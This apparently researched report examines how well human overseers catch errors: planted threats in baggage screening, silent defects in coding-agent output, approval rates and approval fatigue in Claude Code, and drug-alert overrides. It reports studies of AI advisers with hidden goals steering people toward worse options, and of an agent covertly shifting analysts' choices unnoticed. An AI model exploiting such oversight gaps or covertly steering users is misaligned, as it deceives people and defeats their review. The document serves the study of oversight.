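Screeners who caught more planted items also caught more real ones. A screener with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item (1.481 in the results text and 1.463 in the table). From a baseline of 79%, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch roughly 85%, and one a standard deviation below would catch roughly 72%.

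This difference is useful, but how well the auditors hid the item mattered more. Compared with the simplest covert tests, the odds of finding the item were about a third as high in tests of medium complexity and about an eighth as high in the most complex. A catch rate from covert tests therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers make them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, against 21% at this airport.

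The TIP scores in this comparison were based on an average of 1,072 planted items per screener, so the result doesn't show that a score from 100 items would predict covert test results equally well. Buser and colleagues counted planted items from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so they measured an association rather than a forecast. They mention an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

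Screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of real ones, possibly because some planted items look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched 600 TIP images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the planted item was misaligned, such as a bomb lying at an angle in a tray where everything else was straight. Screeners found these items more easily, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

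Easy hiding places had a larger effect on the detection rate, which dropped by about 10 percentage points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered baggage. The software often puts a bomb among a few loose items in a tray, where a real attacker would be unlikely to put one. If the same holds for AI outputs, making planted errors (including software defects) as hard to find as the AI's own errors matters more than keeping them from looking slightly odd.

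### Why a catch rate needs a false alarm rate

Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* (2004), describe an anxious screener who gets a high catch rate by calling most bags dangerous. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the screener rejects, would reveal this. The equivalent for a person checking an AI is the false override rate.

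The signal detection formulas given earlier separate a screener's ability to detect weapons from their general tendency to reject bags. They assume that each bag gives the screener an impression of danger, which varies in strength. The impressions from harmless bags form one bell curve, and those from bags with a weapon form another, centred at a higher value. The screener rejects every bag whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

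Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates determine where the threshold lies on each. If H now stands for the catch rate and FA for the false alarm rate, the threshold lies −z(FA) above the centre of the harmless curve and z(H) below the centre of the weapon curve. Adding the two distances gives d′ = z(H) − z(FA). The response bias c, called the criterion earlier, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centres.

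Take two imaginary screeners, Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items caught (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless bags rejected (FA) | 2% | 19% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 2.05 = 2.90 | 1.28 + 0.88 = 2.16 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.61 | −0.20 |

Ana is better than Ben at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Ben catches more planted items only because he rejects nearly ten times as many harmless bags. The model predicts that Ben would catch 54% of planted items if he rejected only 2% of harmless bags, as Ana does, and that Ana would catch 98% if she rejected 19%, as Ben does. An airport that recorded only catches would rank Ben first and might send Ana for retraining.

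As before, a positive c means that the screener leans towards letting items through. The sign is reversed in Berger and colleagues' model because they treat correct AI advice as the signal.

Ben's false alarm rate is high but realistic. Hofer and Schwaninger's 2005 study found that the share of ordinary cabin bags on which screeners raised an alarm ranged from 0% to 19%. Not all of these alarms were false. Some screeners may have found real weapons, and Buser and colleagues note that many rejected bags contain oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. Cabin systems therefore don't give a usable false alarm rate, and Buser and colleagues had to work without one.

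Screening of checked baggage can avoid this problem. The screeners often sit away from the passengers, so the software can show them complete images of bags that don't exist, some with a bomb and some without. If a screener rejects one without a bomb, that is a false alarm. An organisation that checks AI outputs can do the same by mixing in outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, along with the planted errors.

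### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which draws on millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening, reports that players were very poor at detecting types of item that hardly ever appeared.

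Much of the effect comes from screeners raising their threshold for flagging a bag. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 71 professional screeners took an hour-long test twice, once with threats in 50% of images and once with threats in 12.5%. When threats were rarer, they caught fewer of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Some of this reluctance to flag makes sense, because by the formula given earlier, the best threshold for accuracy rises from 9 with an AI that is right 90% of the time to 99 with one that is right 99% of the time. It makes less sense with bombs, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

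Attention can also drift during a search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) compared searches with targets on 10% and 50% of trials, and interrupted people to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. The study attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Buser's experiment also exposed a weakness in d′. Calculated in the usual way, the screeners' d′ was higher when threats were rare, although there is no obvious reason why they should have become more perceptive. The likelier explanation is that the usual formula wrongly assumes two equally wide bell curves. Impressions of bags with threats vary more, because threats themselves vary. An alternative measure allows for this with a slope *s*, the width of the harmless curve divided by that of the threat curve, which Buser estimated at 0.65:

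dₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* z(FA)]

On this measure, Ana still leads, 2.58 to 2.20, but the gap is about half as large. At Ana's false alarm rate, Ben would catch about 70% of planted items, not 54%. The choice of formula therefore affects comparisons between people with very different false alarm rates.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting helps only if each voter is right more often than wrong.

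If the effect carries over to AI oversight, a catch rate from a study with many errors, such as Irons and colleagues' experiment, will overstate how many errors people catch when they check an AI that is right 99% of the time. These rarity studies used images rather than AI outputs, but the blood-cell task at least required people to judge each case, not just search for an object.

### How planted items change what people catch

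Planting extra targets can reduce the misses that happen because targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, each student did 150 ordinary trials and, either before or after, another 150 with 50 planted targets mixed in. The planted targets raised the catch rate for the ordinary ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, the benefit didn't depend on telling people whether they had found the planted target, so Becker and colleagues conclude that it came mainly from making targets seem more common.

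Planted items therefore change the catch rate they are meant to measure. An airport's TIP score measures how well screeners perform while they regularly see fictional weapons, and they might catch fewer real ones if the airport switched the system off. The size of this effect at airports is uncertain because Becker and colleagues raised the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%, whereas airports plant items in only 1% to 4% of bags.

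It is also unclear whether planting makes people better at spotting targets or only more willing to report them. Chen and Howe planted targets at a much higher rate, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people check every image. In their more realistic experiment, which imitated tumours in breast scans, planting increased both catches and false alarms, with little sign of better sensitivity. They had only 14 initial observers in each experiment, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their letter task produced so few that they couldn't calculate d′.

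Epping and colleagues varied the mix of planted items on a live platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous, and gave feedback on them. With the 50% mix, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced. The mix of planted items thus shifts reviewers' threshold for flagging an item, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix.

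Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fictional weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system's feedback shows that it contains no fictional item. They recommend also running frequent covert tests with real items, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

Planting errors may also help people catch only the kinds of error that are planted. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had encountered most often. If an organisation plants only wrong numbers in AI-written summaries, its reviewers' scores might therefore rise even though the reviewers miss as many omissions as before.

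## People supervising coding agents: hidden defects and judgement calls

Programmers who check an AI's code have to work out what could be wrong with it, because a defect usually looks like any other line of code. They can run automated tests, but a passed test only shows that the code handles the cases in that test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects that the tests didn't cover and measured how often programmers fixed them.

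The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each did six short tasks that involved asking a coding agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they could hand it in once it passed a set of checks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was visibly broken: it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but violated one of the written requirements. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

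In a billing task, for example, the code had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose it.

Participants noticed 32 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, a catch rate of 45%, and fixed 28, a correction rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues use "catch rate" for the 39% figure, which counts only defects the programmer fixed. Results varied widely between tasks.

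| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
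| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The study would have found a correction rate of about 8% if all six defects had been like the one in Conflicts, and about 75% if all six had been like the one in Billing. The 39% it found therefore depends on the choice of defects as well as on the programmers. The participants also did 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often anyone broke that code, so nobody can calculate a false override rate to compare with the 39%.

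### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the messages, test runs and edits to see how far each person got. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example. In 5 it tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In 35 it produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those the programmer looked at the evidence and didn't realise what it meant. Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and two more without a targeted test.

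Recording only whether programmers did any checking of their own would have given a rate of 92%, more than twice the share of defects they fixed.

Participants did much better in the second half of the experiment. Each round had one task of each kind, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had done.

| Step reached on the silent defects | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
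| Checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants didn't check more often in round two, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. In round one, 11 of the 15 people who produced revealing evidence recognised the defect, compared with 19 of 20 in round two. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The second-round figure therefore describes people who had just learned that the agent's code can pass the checks and still be wrong. Practice may also have helped. Programmers at work seldom find out within an hour which bad code they approved, so the first-round figure is probably closer to what they would catch there.

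Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often left some of the test unfinished so they could break the task down and examine the agent's work. Measuring only the amount of finished work would therefore have favoured the people who checked less.

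### Confidence, time and other signs of a good check

Organisations can't plant defects in everything their staff review, so it would be useful to have a way to tell from ordinary work whether someone has checked properly. The simplest way is to ask them. After each task, participants rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements. They gave 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they left a silent defect in the code.

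Participants were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. Their average rating was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in round one, and 4.22 and 3.94 in round two. A company that ordered a second review whenever a programmer's confidence was 3 or lower would have picked up only 9 of the 43 misses. Participants also became little more cautious after seeing their poor first results. Their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell from 4.17 to 4.09, a change small enough to be chance.

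People may not know that they have stopped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, and several said they realized they had stopped only when something went wrong. One had been accepting an AI's answers until it cited an article that didn't exist.

Participants' ratings of how *thoroughly* they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, since people who generally gave high ratings didn't check more than people who gave low ones. Participants also gave the ratings at the end, when someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough. The ratings might be less informative if people had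 to give them before they knew whether they had found anything.

Time on task is also a poor guide to how well people check. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defects they recognised. Comparing times across tasks is misleading too, because participants spent longer on Conflicts, where only one of them fixed the defect, than on Billing, where nine did. A manager could reasonably worry about a review that took half the reviewer's usual time for similar work, but whether a review met a minimum time set for all code would depend mostly on how long the code takes to understand.

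Activity logs were an even worse guide, at least if more activity is supposed to mean better checking. Of 21 measures of keyboard and mouse use, those that track how busy someone is, such as typing speed, deletions and cursor movement, didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. The share of time without typing did differ, at 62% when participants fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. Those who fixed it may have spent the extra time reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make a repair they had requested. Software that rewards constant activity could penalise the better reviewers.

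Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. The watch data didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and the pulse data from the glasses were too noisy to use. The eye-movement results were inconsistent. Overall, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the defect, but the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern.

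Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people check the next piece of code more carefully. Overall it didn't. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visibly broken task and 40% of those that came after. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, not 40%, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They cautiously suggest that a failure makes people alert for a short while and that one success undoes this.

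That account does not easily explain why people fixed just 1 in 11 defects (9%). If alertness simply wore off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39%, as they did before the failure. Only six people contributed those 11 results, and they may have been weaker programmers. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but testing the idea would require a study that varies the gap for far more people.

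### Approval rates

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and the software logs each reply, so the approval rate is one of the easiest figures to collect about human oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

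An approval rate of 97% means an override rate of 3%, and many different catch rates are compatible with that. If *e* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *k* the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* the share of safe requests that the user refuses, then

override rate = *e* × *k* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log records only how many requests users refuse, not how many of those were dangerous. Suppose that users refuse 300 of 10,000 requests and that 10 requests are dangerous. The 300 refusals could include all ten or none of them, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The approval rate rules out a perfect catch rate only if more than 300 requests are dangerous. If 1,000 are, users can't have caught more than 30% of them. Even an ideal reviewer would approve nearly every request from an agent that rarely does anything dangerous.

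The rate also leaves out requests that users never see. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Resilient Cyber reports that new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and an approval rate doesn't count those interventions.

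Code can also go into use without a recorded human review. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, looked at 268 agent-written changes that established public projects had accepted in July and August 2026. Of these, 54.5% had no human reviewer on record, though the person running the agent may still have read the code before submitting it.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what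 they approve.

The 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands comes from a test environment. The testers weren't working on their own projects and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Real users might do better because their own files would be at stake.

Anthropic also gave the commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company published these results when it announced that the classifier would replace individual approvals by default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked or the testers refused in this experiment, so part of the classifier's lead may come from blocking more commands of all kinds.

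Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Sending every command to a person as well as the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who works behind an automatic check needs to be good at catching what the check misses, and the testers' overall catch rate overstates how well they did that here.

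Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, but the figure is not a catch rate either, since users may reject a plan without errors because they prefer another approach.

### When neither option is wrong

Much expert work consists of choices between two defensible options. Catch rates and over-reliance are undefined for these choices because there is no error to catch. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) measured the AI's influence on such choices in a randomised trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, worked with Claude Code on data about a farming cooperative. All three researchers did the work at or with Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

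A fictional cooperative had been paying for an advisory service for farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service had raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it. Along the way they faced four analytical decisions, listed here with the recommendation, as Turner (2026) describes them in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
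| What to measure | Yield for the money spent on running the farm | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust the levels of their results | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to all farms |

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade press article, hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

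Call the two options A and B. The flip rate is how much more often analysts choose A when the agent favours A than when it favours B:

flip rate = P(A, agent favours A) − P(A, agent favours B)

For the four analytical decisions it was 72 percentage points. Since a fair coin has the agent favour each option half the time, the share of decisions on which analyst and agent agree follows directly:

agreement = ½ × P(A, agent favours A) + ½ × [1 − P(A, agent favours B)]

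agreement = ½ × (1 + flip rate) = ½ × 1.72 = 86%

If no analyst picks an option *because* the agent argued against it, the coin determines the analyst's choice in 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. The coin matches that choice in half of those 28, which brings the total number of matches to 86.

The flip rate of 72 points is a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86% agreement rate. Analysts who ignored the agent completely would still agree with it half the time, but their flip rate would be zero. Using a coin to randomise the agent's lean separates its influence from choices that people would have made alone. Without that step, if an agent always recommended yield per hectare and nearly every expert would have used that measure anyway, agreement would be close to 100% even though the agent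 had changed nothing.

The agent stated its position first for 77% of decisions, but some analysts had already taken a side. When the agent then argued for the other side, they switched 60% of the time, KIberblick reports. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 53 percentage points, so only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. This is smaller than the 72-point effect, so committing to a view first may offer some protection. But analysts decided for themselves when to commit, and those who did so early may simply have held stronger views.

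The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). The trial was also less able to detect an effect there, because each analyst made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions. The effect on whether analysts' recommendations contradicted their own estimates was 23 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.110).

The agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would expand the service. An analytical choice that moves the estimate across that threshold can change the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more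 common one. An overseer who reviewed only the final recommendation would have missed the agent's influence on the analytical decisions behind it.

### What following the agent does and doesn't prove

Herdağdelen and colleagues chose decisions for which an expert could defend either option, so none of these analysts made a mistake by following the agent. The flip rate of 72 points therefore measures the agent's influence, not over-reliance. It doesn't show why the analysts followed the agent. Some may have found its case convincing, and others may not have cared much which option they used. KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions.

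Following the AI becomes an error when it recommends a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision was designed to have one best option and three worse ones. Two of the three advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. The same willingness to follow did no visible harm in the farming trial because the researchers had made sure both options were sound.

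The agent may even have improved the farming analyses. IT之家 reports serious flaws in methods or code in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the coin flips decided only which option the agent favoured, not who worked with it. The people who worked without the agent may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with the tools. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the agent could show that the agent caused the gap.

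Analysts who use a coding agent can make fewer coding mistakes while also relying less on their own judgement. That may well be acceptable for a single analysis, but the loss of independence matters more when an organisation asks several analysts for separate opinions. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Ten analysts who use it could therefore reach the same conclusion because the agent gave them the same arguments, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

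You couldn't tell this from the analysts' written reasons. After the task, they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Neither percentage proves much alone. An analyst may repeat an argument because it is a good one, and might have thought of it without help. People also rarely say where they first heard their reasons for a choice, so an analyst who doesn't mention the agent isn't necessarily hiding its influence or even forgetting it. The figures are informative because the coin flips establish that the agent's lean settled most of the analytical decisions, yet the written answers contain hardly any trace of it. KIberblick also notes that analysts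 who followed the lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. Nobody guessed that the agent's position had been assigned.

The trial has limits. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, which may have made it more persuasive than an ordinary agent that merely has a preference. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, so they had little knowledge of their own for judging the agent's arguments. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan before most participants started, but after 17 had.

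These analysts could have supplied a signed recommendation with written reasons, which many organisations treat as evidence of independent judgement. An organisation could use the same design to test how independent its own staff are. It would pick decisions where either option is acceptable, randomise which option the agent favours, and compare the choices staff make. The test doesn't require an answer key, and it works even if no one approves a mistake.

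## Drug-safety alerts: judging whether an override was appropriate

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings their prescribing software shows them. Like the approval rate for coding agents, the log of dismissals doesn't show which decisions were mistakes. Medical researchers identify the mistakes by having clinicians review patients' records and judge each dismissal.

Most of this research is about rule-based software that predates today's AI. The software compares a new prescription with the patient's record and shows an alert if a rule matches, for example because two drugs interact or a dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 interaction rules at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. For a life-threatening combination, the doctor had to stop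 one of the drugs before continuing. For a combination likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu. Milder alerts didn't interrupt the doctor.

The log doesn't always show whether a doctor followed an alert. In 302 of the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, the doctor chose "will monitor as recommended" or "will adjust dose as recommended", which amounts to accepting the advice. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) checked 182 alerts that a Korean emergency department's log listed as not overridden. In at least 155 of them, the patient still got the same prescription, often because the doctor ordered it again within 48 hours.

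The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts can be worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that 68% of typed explanations at two Saudi hospitals were nonsense such as "CCCC".

*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. One cause of such high override rates is alert fatigue. When most alerts are irrelevant, people get into the habit of dismissing them and miss the ones that matter. The override rate also depends on how easy an alert is to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's software stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert,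 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder.

### Three reviews, three very different answers

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied kidney-related alerts at the same 36 practices. Their results differ greatly from the results for interaction alerts and the results from Korea.

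| | Slight and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about | Drug interactions | Kidney function | Dose, age and kidney function |
| Override rate | 60.2% of 24,849 | 78.2% of 4,120 | 92.9% of 382 reviewed |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 | 355 |
| Judged appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% | 95.8% |

The Korean doctors had the highest override rate and the highest override appropriateness (calculated here from Park and colleagues' counts). Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant to the patient, so nearly any override was bound to be appropriate, and the high appropriateness doesn't show that these doctors were the best judges of alerts.

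The researchers also chose their cases differently. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Park and colleagues picked 20 frequently overridden alerts because they expected these to be less relevant. The 7.3% therefore doesn't describe all the department's alerts.

Even within one study, the result depends on what counts as appropriate. Slight and colleagues' 68.2% comes from an initial screening based mainly on how dangerous the drug combination was. They then checked patient records for the 338 overrides judged appropriate and found that the doctor had carried out the intended action in 214. Doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases, but the monitoring took place in only 43. If an appropriate override also requires the doctor to follow through, the figure falls from 68% to 43%.

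*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. The review reports a minimum of 27% for kidney alerts, although its table includes a study with 12%. Because the results vary so much, a hospital can't use a published figure to estimate how well its own doctors handle alerts.

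### Four clinics with the same override rate

Suppose that four clinics each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900 of them. An appropriate override here means dismissing an irrelevant alert.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Clinic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, overridden | 900 | 810 | 810 | 450 |
| Relevant, overridden | 0 | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Relevant, accepted | 100 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
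| Irrelevant, accepted | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Override appropriateness | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Share of irrelevant alerts overridden | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of relevant alerts overridden | 0% | 47% | 90% | 90% |

At Clinic 1, a 90% override rate is ideal, because doctors dismiss every irrelevant alert and accept every relevant one. At Clinics 3 and 4, doctors dismiss 90% of alerts whether or not they are relevant, as they might if they had stopped reading them. Clinic 3 still scores 90% on override appropriateness because 90% of its alerts are irrelevant. Clinic 4 scores 50% for the same behaviour because its software is better and only half of its alerts are irrelevant.

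Clinic 4's doctors dismiss 450 of the 500 irrelevant alerts, a catch rate of 90%. They also dismiss 450 of the 500 relevant alerts, a false override rate of 90%, so only half of their dismissals are appropriate.

Clinics 2 and 3 look identical to anyone who reviews only overrides. Doctors accepted 100 alerts at each clinic, but all 100 were relevant at Clinic 2 and only ten were at Clinic 3. Reviewers therefore have to sample accepted alerts as well to find out what share of relevant alerts doctors override.

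Park and colleagues did this, which makes their study more informative than the other two despite its unusual choice of alerts.

| | Doctor overrode | Doctor accepted | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Although 96% of the overrides were appropriate, doctors dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%, so we can conclude only that they dismissed a large share. A review of overrides alone would have produced only the 96% figure.

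These figures exclude problems for which the software gave no alert. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at a German hospital recorded 244 interventions to make patients' medication safer. The rule-based software prompted only 86 of them.

### Reweighting the reviewed cases

Reviewers often take a similar number of cases from each group so that they see enough of the rare ones. The raw average then gives rare groups too much influence. To correct it, multiply each group's result by that group's share of all overrides, then add up the products:

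overall appropriateness = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *W* is a group's share of all overrides and *p* is the share of its reviewed overrides that were appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues published enough detail to do this calculation for the Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts.

| Alert type | Share of all overrides | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
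| Duplicate drug | 79.5% | 37 | 86.5% |
| Dose range | 11.4% | 36 | 88.9% |
| Drug interaction | 7.3% | 37 | 83.8% |
| Drug allergy (two types) | 0.3% | 74 | 52.7% |
| Five other types | 1.6% | 123 | 89.4% |

The raw figure is 79.5%, and reweighting raises it to about 87%. Allergy alerts made up 24% of the reviewed cases but only 0.3% of all overrides, so they pulled the raw average down.

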